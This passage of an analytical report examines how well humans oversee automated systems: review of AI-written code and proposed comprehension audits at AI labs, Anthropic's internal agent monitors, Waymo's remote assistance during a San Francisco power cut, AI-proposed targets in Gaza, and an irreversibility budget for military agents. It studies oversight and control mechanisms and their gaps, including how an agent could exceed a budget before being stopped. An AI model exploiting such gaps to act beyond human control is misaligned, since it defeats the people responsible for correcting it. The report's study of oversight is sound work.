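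The size of that gap depends on how one averages. If every pull request counts equally, people reviewed 62% of the AI-written ones and 80% of the others in February 2026. When Bodkin and colleagues instead averaged across repositories, giving more weight to those with more regular contributors, the figures were 75% and 76%. The gap probably comes from a limited number of repositories where a few people merge many AI-written changes.

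Counting pull requests equally gives the probability that somebody reviewed a particular AI-written change, which matters to anyone who runs the code. Weighting by contributors better reflects how most developers work, and on that measure they review AI-written code about as often as other code. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that the decline is due to a heavier load rather than a more lenient attitude to AI.

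Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, or almost five per working day. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes by early 2026, compared with about half in 2024. In repositories that were active throughout, the recent rate was about 40%. The paper calls these accounts "fleet operators", but selected them by volume alone and did not establish that they run AI agents. Their share of merged pull requests rose from under 5% to 15%.

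Even when people did review code, they left fewer comments per line. In 2024 they left about one comment for every 250 lines. By June 2026 they left roughly one for every 550 lines of code without traces of AI, and one for every 700 lines of code with them. The drop suggests that reviewers were paying less attention, but AI tools may also write longer code for the same task, and automated reviewers may now raise small points before a person sees them.

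*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a separate analysis of public projects, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for pull requests written by humans. Developers may have been careless with agents' work at first and then started to review it as they would a colleague's.

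In 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with about 22% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer; otherwise it gets less. Excluding that developer is more useful for assessing oversight, because someone who asked for a change and wants it finished is not an independent check on it.

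### AI-written code at the AI companies

The companies that build AI have gone furthest in using it to write code. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from 2026 that AI writes 75% of new code at Google, 80% at OpenAI and over 80% at Anthropic. Amplifying's *claude code*, a page that tracks the product, gives a September figure of over 90% for Anthropic and attributes it to the company's filing for a share offering. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure how carefully people read the code.

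Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Calling review a bottleneck suggests that it is a problem a company should remove. In July, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described the stages companies go through as they use more AI. He placed Anthropic at a stage where automated checks do most of the reviewing and people step in only for exceptions.

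Individual researchers at OpenAI have described something similar. Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as "roon" said staff had little choice but to have one copy of a model read what another had written, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both remarks as evidence that understanding is declining. The remarks are personal and do not show how common the practice is.

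Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This definition doesn't require the person to understand how the work was done.

The same report shows that few cases reach a person. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks, and passed about 50 of them to people. If each took an hour to examine, one person could check all 50 in little more than a working week. These monitors look for dangerous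 behaviour and do not replace code review, but they too depend on automatic checks to choose what a person sees.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees have therefore turned to what the study calls meta-work, such as monitoring agents and building tools to show what they are doing. Citing the study, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures are shares of sessions, not of employees' time.

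Press accounts differ on another figure from the study. Business Today says agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, while *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that waiting for a person causes 80% of the delays. The second claim is much weaker, since it could be true even if agents worked for most of each session and had few delays.

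An unnoticed fault can be harder to undo at an AI company than at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Reverting a faulty line in a training program doesn't undo its effect on a model the program has already trained. The company would have to retrain the model, and might never find out that it needed to.

### Comprehension audits

Since nobody can read everything, Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether the people responsible for AI research still understand it. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose one piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may consist of hundreds of pull requests. The experts choose it either at random or because of a warning sign, such as a sharp fall in review comments.

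The auditors first study the code and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up, and spend up to 90 minutes questioning the people responsible. The team may use software to find and display its work but not to analyse it or produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one person has to explain the design, what the code does and why the team made the main decisions. The team need only be familiar with the results, and nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, because researchers often don't know.

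The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal. Individuals face no penalty, so they have less reason to bluff.

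The paper illustrates this with an invented case. A team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of its code, a person reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes any test run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, nobody knows whether one ever has, and the team fails the audit.

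In a second invented case, an engineer cannot explain an odd result and has given a poor reason for ignoring it, but knows exactly what happened and what remains uncertain. That team passes because the audit tests understanding, which means a team can pass even if its work is wrong.

The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

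1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 10% would fail, it takes 22 audits to have a 90% chance, and if 1% would fail, it takes 230. Audits can therefore show that a company is losing its understanding of its research in general, but they are unlikely to find a single experiment that nobody understands.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two auditors three months and about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. That is about 1,150 hours in total, or roughly 52 per audit. Reviewers could do 2,300 half-hour code reviews in the same total time, enough to cover about as many pull requests as 17 developers at He and colleagues' company now produce in three months. Audits therefore let people learn about a large organisation in little time, though they leave nearly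 all of its code unread.

Finding auditors is probably harder than funding them. They need to know as much as the researchers they question, and most people with that knowledge already work for AI companies. An outside auditor who depends on a company for fees or access may also hesitate to fail it. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, which would give auditors the access they need, but neither commitment covers tests of what staff understand.

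Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. If a trial found no failures, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work well or the audit was too easy. A trial could still measure how often two auditors who grade separately reach the same result. Bodkin and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement.

The proposal may do more good through its effect on work that auditors never examine than through the audits themselves. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that people who feel accountable for their decisions check more and show less automation bias. A developer who might have to explain any piece of work next week has a reason to understand all of it. A trial should measure whether a small risk of an audit is enough to change daily habits.

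### Automated review and the skills of reviewers

Automated review can cover every change within minutes, a large advantage over audits, and it does not tire. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues mostly liked it, and 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews. But 54% said it missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on it too much.

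AI review did not solve the problem of volume either. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Heavy workloads probably lead people to use AI, so this doesn't show that the tools make keeping up harder. Someone still has to decide which of the AI's comments are right, and 28% said that checking them was difficult or slow at least half the time.

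Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as one safeguard among several, but argue that it cannot replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. The opposing view is that human review was never that good, and that a company could test an AI reviewer far more thoroughly than it ever tested its staff. Tests with planted faults would help settle this, as they did for permission prompts, but they would not show who can take over when the AI reviewer is wrong.

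Some evidence suggests that working with AI makes people less able to review code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI came away with a weaker understanding of the concepts and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, which are a reviewer's main tasks. On average, they did not save a significant amount of time.

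The experiments show that people learn less when AI helps them with something new, but not that experienced reviewers forget how to review, so the greater danger may be a shortage of future reviewers. Junior developers have traditionally learned to review by writing code and having senior developers criticise it. Reviewers now say they mentor less, and Anthropic has published similar comments from its own engineers, one of whom said junior colleagues ask fewer questions. Anthropic is also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, according to Wilmers and colleagues. In a few years, companies could have fewer trained reviewers for a larger amount of AI-written code.

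Some remedies take little of the reviewer's time. Among the survey's measures that did not depend on AI tools, developers most often chose a rule requiring authors to check their own work before requesting review. More than a quarter put it among the two most helpful, though the survey did not test whether it reduces faults. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. Changes that could delete or expose data should not be among them, because reverting the code would not undo the harm.

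A company can also set aside a little time for reading code without AI. If every developer at the company in the study read two pull requests a month in full, and looked at the automated review only afterwards, they would cover almost 5% of its output. At an hour per pull request, each developer would spend two hours a month. This would keep reviewers in practice, and the faults they found would help to show how much the automated reviewer was missing.

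## Remote help for driverless taxis

Nobody on board a driverless taxi can take over, so the companies that run them employ remote workers to help when the software is unsure. These requests for help can be more urgent than a pull request awaiting review, because a taxi that stops in an intersection blocks traffic until it moves again. Each worker helps many cars, which works only if few of them need help at once.

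### What a remote worker can do

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, described its remote help system in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to a shared pool of workers. A free worker with the right training reviews the situation and might suggest a path around the obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions and can reject it. The worker then returns to the pool, and their next request may come from a different city. Some requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a car is clean.

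Waymo's remote workers do not watch the cars for signs of trouble, and they cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. The one exception is a tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph from the edge of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla gives its remote workers more control. They can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

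Waymo workers take seconds on average to reply to a car's request for help, and the software usually resolves the problem before the reply arrives. Even a few seconds is too long to prevent a collision, because a car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres a second, so the car has to brake and swerve without help.

A driverless taxi also has to reach a safe state if no answer comes, because the connection can fail and the remote workers can all be busy. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition, and it usually means pulling over. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a missing answer not affect a truck's safety. The truck would pull off the freeway, for example.

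A quick answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car's software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in this case.

### How many cars one person can help

Researchers who study the supervision of robots call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed the measure in the early 2000s. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to deal with it:

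fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If a taxi runs for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes a worker 1 minute, the fan-out is 30/1 + 1 = 31. Each taxi's cycle lasts 31 minutes, and in that time 31 taxis need 31 minutes of help. The worker can stay busy without any taxi waiting only if each request arrives just as the worker finishes the previous one.

Real machines often need help while the person is busy with another. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the supervision of multiple drones, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

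fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Waiting time includes time in the queue, time before a person notices that a machine needs attention, and time for the person to work out what it is doing. If a taxi waits one minute in the queue and another before anyone notices it, the fan-out falls from 31 to 30/(1 + 2) + 1 = 11. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what needed their attention. Waymo's software assigns each request to a free worker, which should remove most of the delay in noticing requests but not the queue.

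The wait depends on how many machines the person oversees. The table below uses a standard queueing model for a fixed group of machines, with the same averages of 30 minutes and 1 minute, but both times vary randomly.

| Cars per worker | Share of time the worker is busy | Mean time from request to completed help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 1.4 minutes |
| 18 | 56% | 2.0 minutes |
| 25 | 75% | 3.1 minutes |
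| 31 | 89% | 5.0 minutes |

When one worker oversees 31 cars, the theoretical fan-out, a car that needs one minute of help waits an average of four minutes to get it. A company that wants the wait and the help together to average two minutes can assign each worker only 18 cars. Sharing one queue among workers raises that number, as long as the cars need help independently of one another.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one worker for about 43 cars. The estimate is rough, because not every car is on the road at once and the 70 include a senior team that deals with collisions and the police. Waymo withheld the actual operating ratio as confidential in its letter to Markey.

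By September the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which still cited the February staffing figure. If the number of workers has not changed, each now serves about 54.

Whether 43 cars is too many for one worker depends on how often they need help. By the simple fan-out formula, a worker who spends 10 seconds on each request could help 43 cars if each car sent a request every 7 minutes. If each request took a minute, each car could send only one every 42 minutes. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often people help their cars, so outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity the workers have.

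### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and found them effective in smaller power cuts.

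Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals went dark, and Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 PM | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and replies slowed |
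| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspended the service and sped up the recall of its cars |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. That is an average of almost two stops per car, though some press and city accounts wrongly reported more than 1,500 stranded cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

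Waymo has not disclosed how long most of the cars were stuck. It gave the regulator no durations beyond the two-minute threshold. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. The 1,593 stops lasted at least 53 hours in total, at a minimum of two minutes each. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion.

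The consequences for emergency services are clearer. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law with a July 2026 deadline requires a person to answer such calls within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

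Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline mostly supports him. The cars had handled dark traffic signals for five hours, and the service kept running for almost an hour after requests for help surged. But the software was also designed to keep a car waiting at the intersection until it got an answer. Waymo's letter describes a car pulling over when it loses its connection, but on 20 December the connection worked and the answers were late, so many cars stayed where they were.

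Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole area as having no power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This one decision in effect replaces hundreds of decisions about single cars, but it needs much more care than a single confirmation because a mistake could affect every car in the area. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many workers it had added.

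### Why an average ratio says little

The power cut made hundreds of cars need help at the same time and for the same reason. The number of cars per worker did not change, and no average ratio can show such a surge.

Suppose that Waymo's 70 workers can each complete two requests a minute, or 140 in total, and that the fleet sends an average of 100 a minute. These rates are invented because Waymo does not publish the real ones. If the cars send requests independently, the total varies from minute to minute with a standard deviation of √100, or 10. It will exceed 140 in less than one minute in 1,000, so the workers can nearly always keep up.

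Suppose the lights go out and 400 additional requests arrive in one minute. Workers can complete 140 requests a minute, but ordinary requests still take up 100 of those, so clearing the backlog at 40 a minute takes ten minutes. If the 400 requests were spread over an hour instead, they would add fewer than seven a minute, and workers could handle them without a backlog at the same ratio of 43 cars per worker.

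A real power cut would be worse than this example, because a car that gets its answer may soon reach another unlit traffic light and send a new request, adding to the backlog while workers are clearing it.

Hiring enough people for the peak would be wasteful. Completing all 500 requests within a minute would take 250 workers, of whom about 200 would have nothing to do on a normal day. A Waymo manager told the March hearing that the company can increase the number of workers as demand rises. That helps with predictable demand, such as a busy Saturday night, but in a sudden power cut the extra workers would have to be available within minutes. Marking an area prevents most of the requests, which is a better use of human time.

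About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines. Markey's office criticises the company because signals take 250 milliseconds to travel between these workers and the cars, compared with 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States. The delay could matter if a worker advises a moving car based on an outdated picture. It is trivial for a car stuck in a queue, because a two-minute wait is 480 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay.

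### One person watching one car

A company could avoid the queue by assigning a person to every car. Uber did this when it tested self-driving cars on public roads. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

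The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the warning to the operator sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

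The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and she looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture. The company had assessed risks and supervised its operators poorly, and had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of their behaviour.

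Uber therefore did not get constant attention, even with one person assigned to watch each car. The operator had to sit through long stretches in which nothing happened, and such conditions produce the vigilance decrement. Remote workers at Waymo have an easier task in this respect, because they learn from each request that a car needs help and roughly why.

But a worker who waits for requests can help only when the software flags its own uncertainty. The Uber system did not sound a warning until it was too late for a person to act, so a remote worker on call would have learned of Herzberg only after the crash. Remote help is a poor substitute for reliable detection and braking in the car, however many workers the company employs.

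### Stopping as a way to gain time

When the software recognises a problem, stopping the car can give remote staff minutes or hours to intervene instead of seconds. A car parked legally at the kerb can wait for hours with little harm beyond delaying its passenger. Stopping in a traffic lane gains less time, because the car starts to cause harm as soon as it holds up an ambulance. The stop then protects people near the car but delays help for people elsewhere.

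For a single car, stopping is usually still right. In a flood, for example, blocking an intersection is better than leaving a passenger surrounded by deep water. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to update their software after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). When heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco in November, several cars stopped and blocked intersections, and Waymo paused its service there.

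Remote help is harder when many cars stop together, because they block one another as well as other traffic. During the December power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, according to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Somebody may have to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if workers handle each request separately. On 4 July 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of battery in a traffic jam near the Golden Gate Bridge, and other stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks sent for them, according to Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). By then, an answer from a remote worker would not have been enough to clear the road.

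Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. If the comparison is fair, that is a large benefit, and a few evenings of blocked traffic would not cancel it. But the figure covers only crashes, so it leaves out harms such as a patient waiting 40 minutes longer for an ambulance. To judge whether the safety benefit outweighs such delays, cities would need figures on how long stopped cars block traffic, which Waymo declined to provide at the hearing.

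Better rules about where and when cars stop would reduce the disruption from slow replies. If a car gets no answer within a minute, it could respond as it would to a lost connection and move out of the traffic lane if it can do so safely. It will not always find a space, so the company also has to keep the queue of requests short. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. This works best when done early, because suspending new rides does not help cars already stuck in traffic.

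San Francisco's fire and emergency departments have suggested connecting their "avoid the area" alerts to Waymo's software. Cars could then stay away from a fire without taking up a remote worker's time. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to doing this.

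## Human approval of targets proposed by AI

An air strike cannot be undone, so whoever approves one has to find any mistakes beforehand. Software can now propose targets faster than people can examine them. The best-known case is the war in Gaza, although the main evidence comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects their account.

### What the officers described

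*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, made the Lavender system public in April 2024. It published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to choose people to attack.

They said that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on everyone else. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but the number changed as officers moved the threshold.

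About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The military then allowed officers to adopt its lists of suspected junior militants without examining the underlying intelligence. The officers said their one remaining check was to make sure the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he had "zero added value as a human", did dozens of targets a day and spent 20 seconds on each, a figure that comes only from him.

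Accounts differ on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. Another officer said it took place only in the first week or two, which would put most of it before the approval that the others described. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 people it checked for 20 seconds, or how many it attacked.

### The military's reply and the outside evidence

The Israeli military told Abraham that these systems are "auxiliary tools" for its officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. It denied having a kill list. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and called the system in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence. But some months earlier it had acknowledged using automatic tools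 "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database.

The military's reply is partly compatible with the officers' accounts, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. A 20-second look may have counted as an independent examination on paper. The military's claim that no system identifies militants is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". It believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

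Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military uses a tool that alerts operators when a marked person arrives at a particular place. This matches a system in Abraham's report called "Where's Daddy?", which officers said they used to bomb people once they were home with their families. But Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. The Guardian also published them, but its report is not independent confirmation because it used the same six testimonies, which +972 had shared. There is therefore good evidence that such tools exist, but the figures of 20 seconds, 90% and 37,000 still depend on the officers' testimony.

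### What an officer can verify

If 90% of the selections were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so a system would make that many mistakes by wrongly marking only about one in 600 of them.

The sample of several hundred could not show how accurate Lavender would be at a lower threshold. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them are probably civilians. B. said that the threshold was lowered on days when officers had run out of targets, and that the system then sometimes listed police officers and civil defence workers as targets. Checking accuracy at the new threshold required a new sample, but the officers do not mention one.

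In 20 seconds, an officer can listen to a voice and decide whether it belongs to a man. This catches a mistake only when the wrongly marked person is a woman. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Any of these men would pass the check. Suppose 10 out of 100 targets are mistakes and two of those 10 are women. The check removes the two women, and eight of the remaining 98 targets are still mistakes. Automation bias may have made matters worse, but even a fully alert officer would have missed those eight, because the procedure did not test for the most common error.

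In ten minutes, an officer could compare the voice with an older recording of the suspect, see whether the phone had recently changed hands, look for another person with the same name, and find out whether the suspect was a policeman. These checks would address several of the errors the officers described. Ten minutes would probably not be enough to establish a suspect's role from several independent sources, as officers once had to do before attacking a senior commander at home.

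More time also helps only if the system shows the officer the recordings and messages behind a score. Human Rights Watch points out that nobody can fully trace how this kind of machine learning arrives at a score. An officer who sees only a name and a score of 87 can do little more in ten minutes than in 20 seconds.

A correct identification can become outdated before the strike. Abraham reports that bombs sometimes hit a house when the intended target was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real time. According to Human Rights Watch, neither phone-mast data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own for a precise attack. People can intervene until the aircraft releases the bomb, which may be days after an officer approved the name, so someone needs to check again shortly before the strike.

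### A shortage of time or a decision about time

One of the officers defended the brief checks, saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target" and that a junior militant did not justify the manpower. The first claim is about how much time the military had, and the second is about how it wanted to use that time.

The claim about hours can be tested against the number of targets struck. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, about 3,500 of them since a truce ended on 1 December. That leaves about 18,500 in the 48 days before the truce, or roughly 385 a day. These targets include buildings, tunnels and equipment that had nothing to do with Lavender, so the last column of the table overstates the number of people to check.

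| Time per check | Everyone on a list of 37,000 | 385 targets struck in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 hours | 64 hours |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 770 hours |

A hundred officers who each spent eight hours a day on checks could spend 20 seconds on each person on the list in about two hours, or ten minutes on each in just under eight days. Spending two hours on each person would take three months, which would be a real constraint for an army at war. But if the officers examined only the targets that aircraft were about to strike, they could spend two hours on almost every one. The military's target division had hundreds of staff, according to a former head of the armed forces, though they had other work and not all of them could have judged the evidence.

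B.'s account suggests that he had time to spare. If "dozens" means 60 a day, his checks took 20 minutes a day. At five minutes each, they would have taken five hours, a heavy load but one that fits into a working day.

Human decisions determined how many targets needed checking. In earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the military bombed in their homes, so officers had a few dozen names to examine. After 7 October, the military extended the policy to every member of Hamas's military wing. B. said superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. Another officer once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. When reviewers ran out of strong cases, the military used the spare capacity to take on weaker ones instead of examining each case for longer.

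The military also saved time on judging how many civilians a strike might kill. Two officers said that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without assessing each case separately. The military says it assesses each target individually.

Some of the officers preferred the machine on principle. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious, because a grieving or angry reviewer may approve strikes that a calm one would refuse. Testing it would mean comparing the system's errors with those of officers who had time and access to the evidence. The military reportedly tested the system once, but none of the officers mentions a test of the reviewers, such as the planted commands that Anthropic used with coding agents.

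On this evidence, the military lacked the time to investigate tens of thousands of people as thoroughly as it had once investigated commanders, but it could have spent more than 20 seconds on each. It could also have attacked fewer people, and it eventually did, mainly to save bombs, according to the officer who said the bombing of junior militants soon stopped.

### Faster targeting and the rules on human judgment

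Other armed forces also use AI to speed up targeting. An American soldier who used Maven, a US military system that finds possible targets in images and other data, told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. In 2026 the United States said that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force.

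Software has also begun to select what reviewers see. According to internal Israeli documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026, Hermes drones over Gaza and Lebanon carried a system that detected and classified targets on board, then determined whether to pass the information to commanders or troops. Reviewers can correct a false alarm from such a system if they examine it properly, but they are unlikely to notice something the software left out of its report, such as a family in a courtyard.

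The law of armed conflict applies to all these systems. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions states these duties most clearly. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the core duties as binding on every state. Human Rights Watch argues that using suspicion scores reverses the presumption of civilian status, because it treats a whole population as possible targets and singles people out for behaviour as ordinary as changing phones.

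The word "feasible" leaves room for disagreement. A commander with 385 strikes to approve in a day can say that spending ten minutes on each is not feasible. Critics can answer that the commander could order fewer strikes. The critics' reading protects civilians much better, because under the commander's reading an army could reduce its legal duties by attacking faster.

American policy has a similar gap. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not require a person to approve each shot. It also concerns weapons, so it barely applies to a database that gives names to an officer who then orders an ordinary air strike. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a treaty banning weapons that work without human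 control or oversight. That treaty might not cover Lavender either, because an officer approved each target.

### A budget for irreversible actions

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) argues that years of UN talks have established the principle of human control without settling how to achieve it. Sahoo proposes several measurable controls for military AI agents, including an irreversibility budget, which limits how much permanent change an agent can cause before a person has to authorise it again.

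Every action a has a score i(a) between 0 and 1. Searching a database scores 0 because it changes nothing, and transmitting permission to release a weapon scores 1. The agent adds up the scores of everything it has done:

total = i(a₁) + i(a₂) + … + i(aₜ).

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask. It also has to show its planned actions and their scores in advance. Here is an example with invented scores and a limit of 1:

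| Action | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Search stored images | 0 | 0 |
| Move a drone closer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share a position with an allied unit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Jam a radio link for ten minutes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Send target coordinates to the artillery | 0.6 | 1.3 |

No single action reaches the limit, so a rule applied to each one separately might allow them all. The budget uses a running total, which is its main advantage over permission prompts. However, the total passes 1 only after the agent has sent the coordinates. A safer version would add each action's score before the agent carries it out, and would have stopped the agent at 0.7.

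Very different actions can also add the same amount to the sum. A hundred small movements at 0.01 each use as much of the budget as one permission to fire. If the commander raises the limit to avoid constant interruptions over small movements, the agent can take more lethal actions before it has to ask. Because no score can exceed 1, a strike that kills one person can score the same as one that kills fifty.

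Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing, each with a budget of 5. An armed agent with the same budget could transmit five permissions to fire before exhausting it. The framework also restricts an agent to reversible actions once less than 60% of its budget remains, but the armed agent could still transmit three permissions before that restriction applied. An action that could kill someone therefore needs its own approval, however much of the budget remains, much as a long computer task needs a check immediately before any irreversible step. The budget is better suited to limiting the accumulation of smaller effects.

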